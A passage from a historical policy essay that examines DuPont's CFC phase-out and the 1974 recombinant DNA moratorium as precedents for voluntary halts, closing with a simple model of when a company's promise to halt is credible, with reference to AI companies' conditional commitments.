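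DuPont's 1975 promise did make some difference in the end. McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, so DuPont could hardly call the panel's report disreputable, and Heckert had restated the promise in writing eleven days before the report appeared. Most industries that used CFCs responded to the same findings by insisting that the Protocol's 50 per cent cut was enough. DuPont could have said so too, but it would have had to explain why a measured loss of ozone over North America and Europe did not count. The promise took thirteen years to have this effect, and throughout that time DuPont was free to decide how much evidence was enough, as AI companies mostly are under their conditional commitments.

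### Science, profit, regulation and customers

DuPont said it was following the science. Dwight Bedsole, a company official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the decision. The timing partly supports him, since DuPont reversed itself nine days after the panel reported, and the commercial outlook for substitutes had changed little between 4 and 24 March. But managers also knew that the findings would lead governments to tighten the treaty, so the science may have influenced them partly by changing what they expected from regulators.

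Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont made the real decision in 1986, which would explain why nobody needed to discuss money in March 1988. In their account, DuPont wanted governments to restrict CFCs because only that would create a market for substitutes. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, and the company had to offer large customers substantial discounts. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price, and they were difficult enough to make that few rivals could follow. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were freely available, but worldwide restrictions would force them to. Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's CFC division, said openly that with 70 per cent of a $3 billion market about to disappear through regulation, "there is a tremendous market potential".

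This fits the company's research budget very well, since DuPont dropped the work when regulation receded and revived it in 1986. But if DuPont was eager for a ban, it is odd that Heckert, its chairman, wrote to turn down three senators who were offering to help bring one about. DuPont also had no product ready to sell. Steed told the Los Angeles Times that a promising replacement for a CFC solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. It seems more likely that DuPont wanted slow, predictable restrictions that applied to everyone, and accepted faster ones when it no longer expected to get slow ones.

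(Another version of the profit story, which Mostafa Tolba of the United Nations Environment Programme repeated in 1990, is that the chemical companies wanted new products because CFCs had lost their patent protection. General Motors patented the CFC family around 1929, and American patents then lasted 17 years. The basic patents had therefore been dead for about four decades when DuPont changed its mind.)

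Fear of American regulation explains DuPont's actions in 1986 and 1987 at least as well as hope of profit. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. By March 1987 the US government was proposing a 95 per cent cut worldwide over 10 to 15 years, as the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion* reported. An environmental group had also won a court order obliging the EPA to issue rules, and in December 1987 the agency proposed halving American emissions, according to *EPA to cut US CFC production to protect ozone in stratosphere*, a news item in Science. Rules for the United States alone would have made DuPont cut back while ICI and Atochem carried on, as had happened with the aerosol ban. DuPont made its support for the Protocol depend on assurances from American officials that European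 producers would gain no advantage from it.

Regulation is a weaker explanation for DuPont's March 1988 decision, because the company went further than its own government. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, first called for a complete phase-out that September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). There is also little sign that DuPont feared being sued by, for instance, skin-cancer patients. Neither Maxwell and Briscoe nor Falkner lists such suits among its motives, and the lawsuit that mattered was against the EPA.

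Falkner puts more weight on the companies that bought CFCs. These companies clearly led in 1975, but in the late 1980s most of them took little part in the argument until governments had signed the Protocol, and DuPont's phase-out announcement alarmed those with expensive equipment to maintain. So customers did not push DuPont into its decision, but they largely determined how quickly CFCs disappeared afterwards. Electronics firms such as AT&T and Nortel found that they could clean circuit boards with other liquids, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning, and world use of the solvent CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners waited for the chemical industry to offer substitutes, and their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990.

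*DuPont's Choice* (2026), an INSEAD business-school case, classifies the episode as "enlightened self-interest" and asks why DuPont did not act in the early 1970s. The dates suggest that competition was the reason. In the 1970s, stopping would have meant losing customers to competitors, but from 1986 DuPont could expect its competitors to face the same limits. The Ozone Trends Panel's findings then determined the month in which DuPont committed to a full exit.

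### How a substitute made the exit affordable

DuPont could consider giving up CFCs because it expected to sell substitutes to the same customers. The substitutes would be more expensive, but the increase could be small relative to the price of the finished product. Suppose a refrigerator contained a kilogram of CFCs at $1.50, about the going rate in 1987. At ten times the price, the manufacturer would pay an extra $13.50 on an appliance that sold for hundreds of dollars. An expert team assembled by the EPA that year estimated that the new chemicals would cost only three to five times as much to produce as CFCs.

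The transition was a large and uncertain investment for DuPont. The company spent over $30 million on substitute research in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any competitor, and each new chemical needed plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The world market at stake was worth about $2.7 billion a year. In January 1991 DuPont launched its Suva line of replacement refrigerants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Unveils Ozone-Saving Refrigerants* (1991). Less than three years earlier, its officials had said replacements would take at least five years.

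The treaty could also make CFCs themselves more profitable for a while, because forcing every producer to make less would raise the price of what they could still sell. In the summer of 1988 the EPA estimated that this could add $7.2 billion to the industry's profits, as the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty* reported. Officials worried that companies would delay moving away from CFCs to collect the extra profit. Steed replied that DuPont expected no windfall. Congress put an excise tax on CFCs the following year.

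DuPont earned less from substitutes than it had hoped. Electronics companies did without a replacement solvent, and European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than anything DuPont offered. Andersen and colleagues calculate that by 2017 other fluorinated chemicals had replaced CFCs in only about 15 per cent of their former uses. But chemical companies kept most of the refrigeration and air conditioning markets, which DuPont had always counted on for growth.

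### Patents before and after the Protocol

If the industry already had good substitutes in 1987, the Protocol required very little of it. When DuPont changed sides in 1986, European producers suspected that it had made a technical breakthrough. Dialogue Earth argues more mildly that technology opened the way for political agreement, and notes that DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives just before and after governments signed the treaty.

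Dugoua tested the idea by counting American patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 candidate substitutes. The counts were low and flat until 1987 and then climbed steeply. To allow for a general rise in chemical research, she compared the substitutes with a group of industrial air pollutants that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. By this comparison, the Protocol raised patenting on substitutes by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent. A second method, which weighted the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier record, gave smaller increases of about 135 and 180 per cent.

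Dugoua found that patents rose gradually after the treaty, with no initial spike, and that the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that companies did not already have finished inventions, which they should have rushed to patent as soon as the treaty made them valuable. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but in 1987 they still lacked a cheap way to produce them on a large scale, toxicity results, and equipment that would run on them.

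The study is less helpful for separating the treaty's effect from DuPont's. The Protocol, the Ozone Trends Panel's report and DuPont's phase-out announcement all came within about six months, too close together to distinguish their effects using yearly patent counts. Some of the increase that Dugoua attributes to the Protocol may have been a response to the news that the world's largest CFC producer was leaving the business.

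### What other producers did

By August 1988, Allied-Signal and a smaller American producer, Pennwalt, had also said they would stop making CFCs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs had warned colleagues that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont didn't, and he wanted the company to get the credit.

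In Germany, Hoechst declared support for an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 per cent cut. The following April it set a 1995 deadline, which Solvay also adopted. Hoechst had good reasons of its own to stop, since Greenpeace was campaigning against it and CFCs made up only half a per cent of its turnover. In 1994 it became the first chemical company to stop CFC production, ahead of DuPont.

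Atochem opposed the Protocol until the end of the negotiations and then accepted it grudgingly. ICI was slow to accept the science even after the signing, but it invested in HFC-134a and raced DuPont to produce it. When DuPont announced its phase-out, an ICI manager, Mike Harris, said it had been "quite clear" that fully halogenated CFCs, the kind the treaty controlled, would eventually go. Japanese companies were also competing to supply substitutes. One of them, Daikin, joined DuPont, Atochem, Allied-Signal and four others in sharing toxicity tests on a substitute for some foam and solvent uses, according to The Scientist's *Industry Briefs*. Thirteen producers founded two wider programmes of this kind in 1987 and 1988. They shared safety data, which everyone needed, but mostly kept their manufacturing methods secret.

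None of these companies took over customers that DuPont had abandoned, because DuPont had not yet abandoned any. It went on selling CFCs under the same quotas as its rivals. The Protocol limited production in every major producing country and threatened outsiders with trade restrictions, so a competitor that wanted to exploit DuPont's exit had little room to expand. (DuPont took the opposite role after 2000, when 3M gave up a different group of fluorinated chemicals and DuPont began making one of them itself.)

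The treaty is probably the main reason producers moved together. DuPont's announcement had more effect on how far they went. In March 1988 the official goal was to halve production. By making its announcement, DuPont showed governments that the leading manufacturer considered zero production achievable, and made it awkward for other producers to call it impossible. The EPA adopted zero production as its goal six months later, followed by the European Community and President Bush in March 1989 and the parties to the Protocol in June 1990. The panel's findings were also pushing governments toward that goal, so they might well have adopted it without DuPont, perhaps a year or two later.

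### Replacement chemicals and sales in poorer countries

Greenpeace complained that DuPont had replaced one harmful product with others. Some of the replacements, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), still contain chlorine and destroy ozone, though much less of it. The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), including HFC-134a, do not destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. DuPont defended both. In 1991 it urged the EPA to end CFCs sooner while lobbying to keep HCFCs legal for longer. In 1992 it helped win an exemption that let large buildings use HCFCs in air conditioning until 2030.

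Greenpeace showed that refrigerators could work without chlorofluorocarbons or their fluorocarbon substitutes. In 1992 it arranged for DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. The established German companies campaigned against the design and then adopted it, and by 1996 it had 90 per cent of the German household market. American safety rules effectively kept it out of the United States.

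The criticism is fair but incomplete. Governments eventually accepted it, agreeing in 2016 at Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. But the substitutes were considerably better than the CFCs they replaced. Andersen and colleagues put the warming effect of CFC-12 at 10,200 times that of carbon dioxide, weight for weight, and that of HCFC-22 at 1,750 times. A stricter policy in 1988 might have produced hydrocarbon refrigerators sooner, or might have led appliance makers to fight for CFCs.

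More seriously, when DuPont took another full page in the New York Times in April 1992 to say that it would stop selling CFCs "as soon as possible", it limited the promise to the "US and other developed countries". The Protocol allowed developing countries to go on using CFCs until 2010, and Greenpeace accused the industry of dumping an obsolete product on them. Their governments had asked for the extra time, arguing that rich countries, which consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs, had caused the problem. They also secured a fund to help pay for the switch. But DuPont did not have to use the extra time, and its 1975 promise to stop production had made no exception for poorer countries.

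### When production actually stopped

DuPont named 2000 as its end date for CFCs about 20 months before the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990 set the same year. The table compares the company's successive targets with US legal requirements. The main source for the requirements is the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

| Date | DuPont's own target | Legal requirement |
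|---|---|---|
| March 1988 | Stop when substitutes are available | None in force |
| 1989 | Stop by 2000 | Halve production by 1998 |
| November 1990 | Stop by 2000 | Stop by 2000 |
| October 1991 | Stop by 1996 | Stop by 2000 |
| November 1992 | Not restated | Treaty parties agree on 1 January 1996 |
| 1993 | Stop in 1994 | Final EPA rule for a full phase-out |

In January 1990 DuPont testified that a phase-out deadline of July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects such industry predictions. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported that, twenty-one months later, the company chose 1996 as its own target after a United Nations assessment found that ozone was being lost faster than expected. DuPont had evidently far overestimated the disruption that stopping would cause.

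By 1993 DuPont was planning to stop producing CFCs in 1994, ahead of the legal deadline. The car industry objected because about 140 million American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFCs, and manufacturers were only starting to fit systems for HFC-134a. They feared a shortage, and drivers would face larger repair bills. According to Falkner, the US government asked DuPont to keep producing for another year, and DuPont agreed. The request is usually attributed to the EPA and dated to 1993. Falkner writes only of "the U.S. government" and relies on a trade report from 12 January 1994, which is consistent with a request at the end of 1993. The EPA had announced its final rule to end production weeks earlier, on 30 November (EPA (1993)).

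CFC production for most uses in the United States and other developed countries ended around the legal deadline of 1 January 1996, with the European Community aiming for 1995. Developing countries continued producing CFCs for years afterwards.

DuPont's commitment of March 1988 was voluntary, since no law then in force required it to stop making CFCs and the treaty it supported called for only half as large a cut. The commitment went further than American law for 32 months. But DuPont made and sold CFCs throughout that period, and by the time it closed the plants, the law required as much. Only its plan to stop in 1994 would have put it clearly ahead of its legal obligations, and it dropped that plan at the government's request.

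## The 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium and agreement among peers

DuPont gave up CFCs only when it could expect its competitors to face the same limits. The biologists who called for a moratorium in July 1974 had no treaty to enforce it, but they asked rival laboratories worldwide to stop at the same time, and as far as anyone has shown, those laboratories did.

To make recombinant DNA, scientists cut the DNA of different organisms with restriction enzymes, each of which cuts at a particular sequence of chemical letters. The enzyme EcoRI leaves short loose strands at each cut, and these "sticky ends" will pair with any other DNA that EcoRI has cut, whatever the species. A second enzyme seals the join. Researchers often splice the foreign DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *Escherichia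 coli*. As the bacteria multiply, they copy the foreign gene too. This copying makes the technique useful, but it also worried people in 1974 because *E. coli* lives in human intestines and can pass genes to bacteria that cause disease.

### Berg stops alone

Paul Berg of Stanford University had already halted an experiment unilaterally. In 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. She described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene from person to person. Berg was furious, according to the Distillations podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025). But he asked friends and colleagues for their views, could not convince himself that the experiment was risk-free, and halted it in December.

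The decision put his laboratory at a disadvantage. In 1972 Mertz found that EcoRI made splicing far easier, reducing the number of enzymes needed from six to two. She later said that a bright high-school student could have managed it. She still did not put her SV40 hybrid into bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that the suspension inadvertently left an opening for Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They used plasmids instead of tumour viruses and became the legal inventors of gene cloning.

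Not all scientists followed Berg's example. By early 1974, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some were requesting plasmids to do the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. Berg recalled being "really shocked" by the requests.

### What the letter asked for

In June 1973 Boyer told a Gordon Research Conference, one of a series of informal scientific meetings in New England, that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two of the researchers present asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee, and to publish the request. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, calls this reaction unprecedented. (Fredrickson was director of the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main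 American funder of medical research, when it issued its rules on recombinant DNA.)

The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. Four more scientists added their names before the committee released its letter on 18 July. Boyer and Cohen were among them, although the letter restricted their own line of research.

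In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked "scientists throughout the world" to defer two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. Type 1 was building plasmids that would give bacterial strains antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where the strains did not already have these traits. Type 2 was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

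The committee treated DNA from animals themselves more leniently. It asked only that scientists "carefully weigh" plans to join such DNA to plasmids and not undertake the work lightly. This was the work with commercial promise. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Boyer and Cohen to put a frog gene into bacteria, and in May 1974 the New York Times reported that bacteria might one day make insulin by the same method. The moratorium did not cover such work. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), the committee kept its list short partly to make colleagues more likely to accept it.

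The letter also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. Anyone who agreed to stop therefore knew roughly when the moratorium would be discussed again, and by whom.

### Asilomar ends the pause and tightens some rules

About 150 molecular biologists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended on the condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

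The scientists had learned rather little about the hazards during the pause. Berg's organising committee had asked three working groups to bring draft reports, but the group on animal viruses arrived without realising its draft was due and wrote one after dinner on the first night. When James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium, Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

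The most useful progress came during the conference. Sydney Brenner, a British delegate, argued for "biological containment", which meant working with bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A group of specialists stayed up that night and by morning had designed on paper a safer virus for carrying genes into bacteria. The following evening, a panel of lawyers frightened the audience by explaining who might be liable if the research hurt somebody. Berg told Grace that this session had changed the outcome quite dramatically, because participants now felt they could not leave without making a recommendation.

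On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people opposed the organisers' full statement, but they included Watson and Cohen, two of the eleven signatories of the letter. The statement, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published as *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched experiments to four levels of containment. The requirements ranged from little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks and showers.

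| Experiment | Letter of July 1974 | Asilomar statement of 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria new toxin genes | Defer | Defer |
| Giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance | Defer | Proceed with containment, moderate or high for established human pathogens |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids | Defer | Proceed with moderate containment, mostly in weakened hosts |
| Joining the DNA of mammals to plasmids | Weigh carefully | Proceed with moderate containment, only in weakened hosts |
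| Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | No separate rule | Defer |
| Growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that can make harmful products | No separate rule | Defer |

For mammalian genes, the end of the moratorium made the rules stricter. In January, scientists only had to think carefully before cloning a rat gene. Now they needed a moderate-containment laboratory and weakened bacteria, and nobody had suitable bacteria yet. According to the statement, these would become available "in the near future". Most research was allowed to restart in March 1975, but much of it had to wait.

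### Seven months, two years or four

The moratorium lasted 216 days, from the letter's publication in Science to the vote at Asilomar. This was the only period when restraint depended solely on agreement among peers.

The wait was about 23 months if counted until the NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. The NIH published them officially in July. It had used the Asilomar statement as interim rules for the laboratories it funded since the day after the conference. Watson complained for years about the time he had lost and remembered "a couple of year delay", which fits this count better than the first.

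Experiments that Asilomar continued to prohibit, such as cloning toxin genes, were off limits for much longer. According to Fredrickson, the NIH did not substantially relax the conference's terms until the end of 1978, nearly four and a half years after the letter. By then most researchers were obeying their funder. The NIH guidelines were never law, but a university scientist who ignored them could lose a grant.

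### Why rival laboratories stopped

Such a request had no precedent, and David Baltimore, one of the signatories, doubted that a small group could make it work. It helped that the request was small. Most work in molecular biology could continue, and a laboratory that complied would lose only months.

The need to publish was probably the strongest pressure on scientists to comply. Scientists earn credit for a discovery by publishing it first, in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment. The letter had appeared in Science, Nature and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, where ambitious molecular biologists most wanted to publish. Anyone who did a deferred experiment in the autumn of 1974 could either keep the result secret and get no credit, or announce it and explain why they had gone ahead. This pressure is much weaker on companies, which can profit from a secret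 process for years.

The field was also small enough for the leading people to know one another, and several of them had signed. Scientists who wanted Cohen's plasmid had to ask him for it. (Competition law did not concern university scientists who were putting off experiments.)

NIH funding gave the request extra weight. The NIH paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and the agency also supported some European laboratories. Grace points out that nobody enforced the moratorium, so funders had at most an indirect influence during those seven months. But few scientists would have wanted to explain a breach to colleagues who might soon review their grant applications.

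The reliance on reputation may have discouraged dissent. Cohen recalled that people at Asilomar who disagreed were afraid to say so, and that he had never before seen scientists afraid to speak their minds about science. If he was right, the near-unanimous vote overstates how many participants were convinced.

### Whether everyone complied

*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) says that the moratorium "was universally observed". The National Library of Medicine repeats the phrase. Grace also reports universal compliance, but her source is a 2004 article by Berg. So the claim rests largely on the word of the people who organised the moratorium and had reason to be proud of it. The organisers had no inspectors and did not ask laboratories to declare their work.

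Still, nobody seems to have documented a breach of the moratorium in the fifty years since, although the field was full of rivals who would gladly have exposed one. Yi went through correspondence in the Stanford archives and found a bitter quarrel about patents, but no sign of forbidden experiments. At least one scientist gave up work he had already begun. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent the signatories a 16-page memorandum pledging to cease the type 1 experiments "that I was currently engaged in". The safest conclusion is that no openly working scientist is known to have breached the moratorium.

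Researchers did not follow the later guidelines as closely. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, began using a plasmid called pBR322 to clone the rat insulin gene. The NIH had approved the plasmid but not yet certified it, and Ullrich mistakenly thought approval was enough. His colleagues discovered the error on 4 February. They kept working with the clones, showed that one contained insulin sequences, and only later destroyed them.

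When the team published its insulin result in Science, it said it had used a different plasmid, which the NIH had certified only three weeks before the team finished the experiment. Some people suspected that the paper did not describe what had happened. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists racing to clone insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

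A more flagrant breach followed in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy without his university's permission. The NIH withdrew some of his funding. Both cases came after the moratorium had ended, when the rules were more complicated and there was much more to gain by breaking them.

### The patent and the first companies

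Competition over patents continued during the moratorium. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's inventions, had read the New York Times article of May 1974 and persuaded a reluctant Cohen that the university should patent gene cloning. Cohen submitted his invention disclosure on 24 June, a month before the letter he had signed was published, and Stanford applied for the patent in November.

The application did not break the moratorium, because filing it required no deferred experiments. Stanford also had a deadline, since American law requires inventors to apply for a patent within a year of publishing an invention. But the university was trying to patent the technique while some of its professors were telling other scientists to slow down, and Reimers acknowledged in a memo that this looked bad. Berg knew of the application and feared that publicity would derail the Asilomar conference.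 Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away any claim to be inventors. When Helling asked Cohen about the patent at the conference, Cohen would not discuss it.

Stanford answered its critics by arguing that the patent could make research safer. Cohen told a meeting in June 1976 that the university would require companies that licensed the patent to follow the NIH guidelines. This would have filled a gap, since the NIH could withhold grants from a university but had no power over a company that did not want one. Yi is sceptical, and cites the UCSF episode as a sign that the commercial races of those years were not under effective control.

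Boyer and a young venture capitalist, Robert Swanson, had founded Genentech in April 1976. The guidelines affected its plans almost at once. They required a laboratory with the highest security level, P4, for cloning human insulin DNA, because natural human DNA might carry unknown fragments of viruses. Boyer did not want to work in one. In February 1977 Genentech hired two chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build an insulin gene from scratch that would contain only the instructions for insulin. Genentech had bacteria making the protein by September 1978 and signed a contract with the drug maker Eli Lilly.

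Genentech got around the guidelines by using a synthetic gene, which still served their purpose because it avoided the hazard they were meant to control. The company also beat university teams that kept using natural DNA. The guidelines pushed Genentech towards a safer method and did it no commercial harm.

It is harder to say how far other companies followed the guidelines by choice. Baltimore told Grace that "everyone in the industry obeyed every RAC recommendation", referring to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the NIH body in charge of the guidelines. Grace adds that companies had more money than universities to spend on safety and more reason to fear lawsuits, and concludes that they followed the rules more rigorously than most academic laboratories. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on one organiser's recollection forty years later, and companies did not have to report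 their work to anyone. Even Genentech is an imperfect example of voluntary compliance, because it did some of its first research in Boyer's university laboratory, where the NIH rules applied.

Companies also had a political reason to behave. Members of Congress proposed several laws on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, and a scandal at a drug company would have made those bills more likely to pass.

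### Foreign laboratories and a secret weapons programme

British scientists disliked the tone of the letter more than its substance. Ephraim Anderson, who studied plasmids at the Public Health Laboratory Service, complained that it could have been "presented less pompously". His complaint was partly understandable, because Nature had accidentally dropped a word, which made the letter appear to ban his long-standing research. Ken Murray of Edinburgh wrote a more conciliatory note. The British government's advisers set up their own inquiry under Lord Ashby, which concluded in January 1975 that the research should continue with precautions. The Asilomar conference reached the same conclusion a month later, and official bodies in several countries then adopted guidelines like the NIH's.

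There is no sign that a laboratory in Britain or elsewhere in western Europe used the pause to overtake the Americans. The pause lasted only seven months, and European scientists wanted credit from the same journals as the Americans. Some foreign rules later proved convenient, as when Walter Gilbert of Harvard, another competitor in the insulin race, took part of his team's work to a P4 laboratory in Britain.

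The Soviet Union was the main exception. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing germ weapons, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. One aim was to make the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. This was close to what the letter had called a type 1 experiment, but with far more dangerous organisms than *E. coli*. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

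Soviet biologists attended Asilomar, and one of them said as the meeting closed that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. This was not true of his own country, though he may not have known that.

The Soviet programme may not have broken the moratorium in the strict sense. In 1974 it was still building its institutes, and its biologists were behind the Americans in gene splicing, so they may not have been ready to do any of the deferred experiments. But if they had done one, the organisers would not have found out. The pressures that worked well in Cambridge and Palo Alto did not apply to Soviet military scientists, who had no need to publish, did not apply for American grants, and did not care what Berg thought of them.

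Asilomar did nothing to close this gap. Baltimore announced at the opening session that military uses were off the agenda, and Berg later explained that participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. One working group, however, recommended an international ban. It is uncertain how much recombinant DNA changed the weapons themselves, and Baltimore told Grace that a weapon maker would still do better with natural organisms.

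### Scientists judging their own work

The oldest criticism of Asilomar is that scientists wrote the rules for themselves. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists were not "capable of wisely regulating this development alone" and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed it. Berg had chosen the participants, and nearly all of them wanted the research to go ahead. Several of those involved admitted to Grace or to earlier interviewers that scientists tended to see danger in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack, who had been the first to raise concerns, thought he would probably have rationalised away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

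Berg and Singer replied that public debate did follow and helped build support for moderate rules. They also thought the organisers had good reason to leave out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people, since time was short and such applications were "certainly not imminent". Baltimore and Berg both told Grace that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions.

This defence is fair for human genetic engineering, which was decades away, but not for commerce. Stanford had filed its patent application three months before the conference, and Berg knew about it. A session on who would own the technique and who would supervise companies would have been timely. The NIH conceded part of the argument about outsiders in 1979, when it enlarged its advisory committee to include a wider range of people.

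Other scientists complained that the whole alarm had been a mistake. By 1995 Berg and Singer accepted that those who had seen no risk were right. Researchers had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Some reassuring evidence was already available at Asilomar, where Anderson and a colleague presented results suggesting that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. But the discussion moved too fast for participants to take it in. In 1977 another conference finally dismissed the danger that the strain could become a serious pathogen.

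The moratorium deferred some of the experiments that could have measured the risk. But as Grace notes, someone can reasonably prepare for a disaster without thinking it likely. Waiting seven months did little harm compared with what an epidemic would do, and in July 1974 nobody could rule an epidemic out. The controversy also did some good that had little to do with recombinant DNA. Biochemists had been sucking up cultures by mouth and pouring bacteria down the sink, and they now had to learn how microbiologists handled germs.

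The public stayed alarmed for longer than scientists did. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT for several months, even though the NIH had just issued its guidelines. Self-regulation had kept Congress from passing a law, but some people who lived near laboratories were not satisfied. McElheny, whose New York Times article had caught Reimers's eye, warned in *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) that irrationality could derail the debate on gene editing too.

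These arguments continued at the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. The Distillations podcast *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with Berg refusing to say whether he regretted raising the alarm. In it, the historian Matthew Cobb defends the principle, saying that scientists should ask whether a new step is right before they take it. Yi calls the intention behind the moratorium laudable but thinks the moratorium failed to deal with commercial motives and demanded sacrifices from pioneers such as Mertz. That seems about right, although Mertz lost more from the earlier halt in Berg's own laboratory than from the moratorium, because once everyone had agreed to stop, stopping no longer meant losing the discovery to somebody else.

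### How far ahead the biologists looked

Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of AI, to find out whether Asilomar was an example of people preparing for a danger at least fifteen years in advance. She found that it was not. Baltimore told her that the participants had spent little time on anything more than five years away because they were busy with what was already possible.

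She also found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technique many years ahead, and Baltimore said it had taken him completely by surprise. But according to Yi, Peter Lobban, a graduate student in Berg's department, proposed splicing genes from higher organisms into bacteria in November 1969, more than four years before the letter, so they would make useful products such as human hormones. Lobban was describing the benefits, though. The hazards got serious attention only in 1971, when Mertz was nearly ready to do the experiment, and scientists did not collectively halt the work until other laboratories were asking for the plasmids to do it themselves.

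## What makes a promise to halt credible

Scientists probably kept to the 1974 moratorium partly because they needed to publish their work. Companies don't have that need, so outsiders need some other reason to believe a company will keep its word once doing so becomes expensive.

The economist Thomas Schelling developed much of the theory of commitment. His central idea, as he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this will not expect it to. A company that promises a halt usually wants something in return, such as a delay in legislation. According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, a threat burdens the person making it when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. Once legislators have agreed to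 wait, the company has a motive to back out because keeping its promise still means giving up profits.

A costly signal is an action too expensive for anyone insincere to take. An insincere company can announce a halt as easily as a sincere one, so outsiders learn little from the announcement. They learn more when a company dismantles a factory, because only a company that expected to stay out of the business would do that. The company would also have to rebuild the factory before it could break its promise.

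### When a halt should hold

Outsiders can expect a company to keep a halt while

*g* < *p* × *L*

where *g* is the profit the company forgoes in each period, *p* is the chance that somebody notices a breach in that period, and *L* is the loss a breach would bring if somebody did. The loss might consist of fines, departing customers and staff, or a harsher law.

The table uses invented figures for one company. Each row changes one number from the row above.

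| Situation | Profit forgone per quarter | Chance of notice | Loss if noticed | Expected loss | Should the halt hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the halt | $10m | 20% | $100m | $20m | Yes |
| The market grows | $30m | 20% | $100m | $20m | No |
| An inspector arrives | $30m | 50% | $100m | $50m | Yes |
| Customers stop caring | $30m | 50% | $40m | $20m | No |

A breach with a 20 per cent chance of discovery each quarter lasts five quarters on average, so in the first row it would earn the company about $50 million before costing it $100 million.

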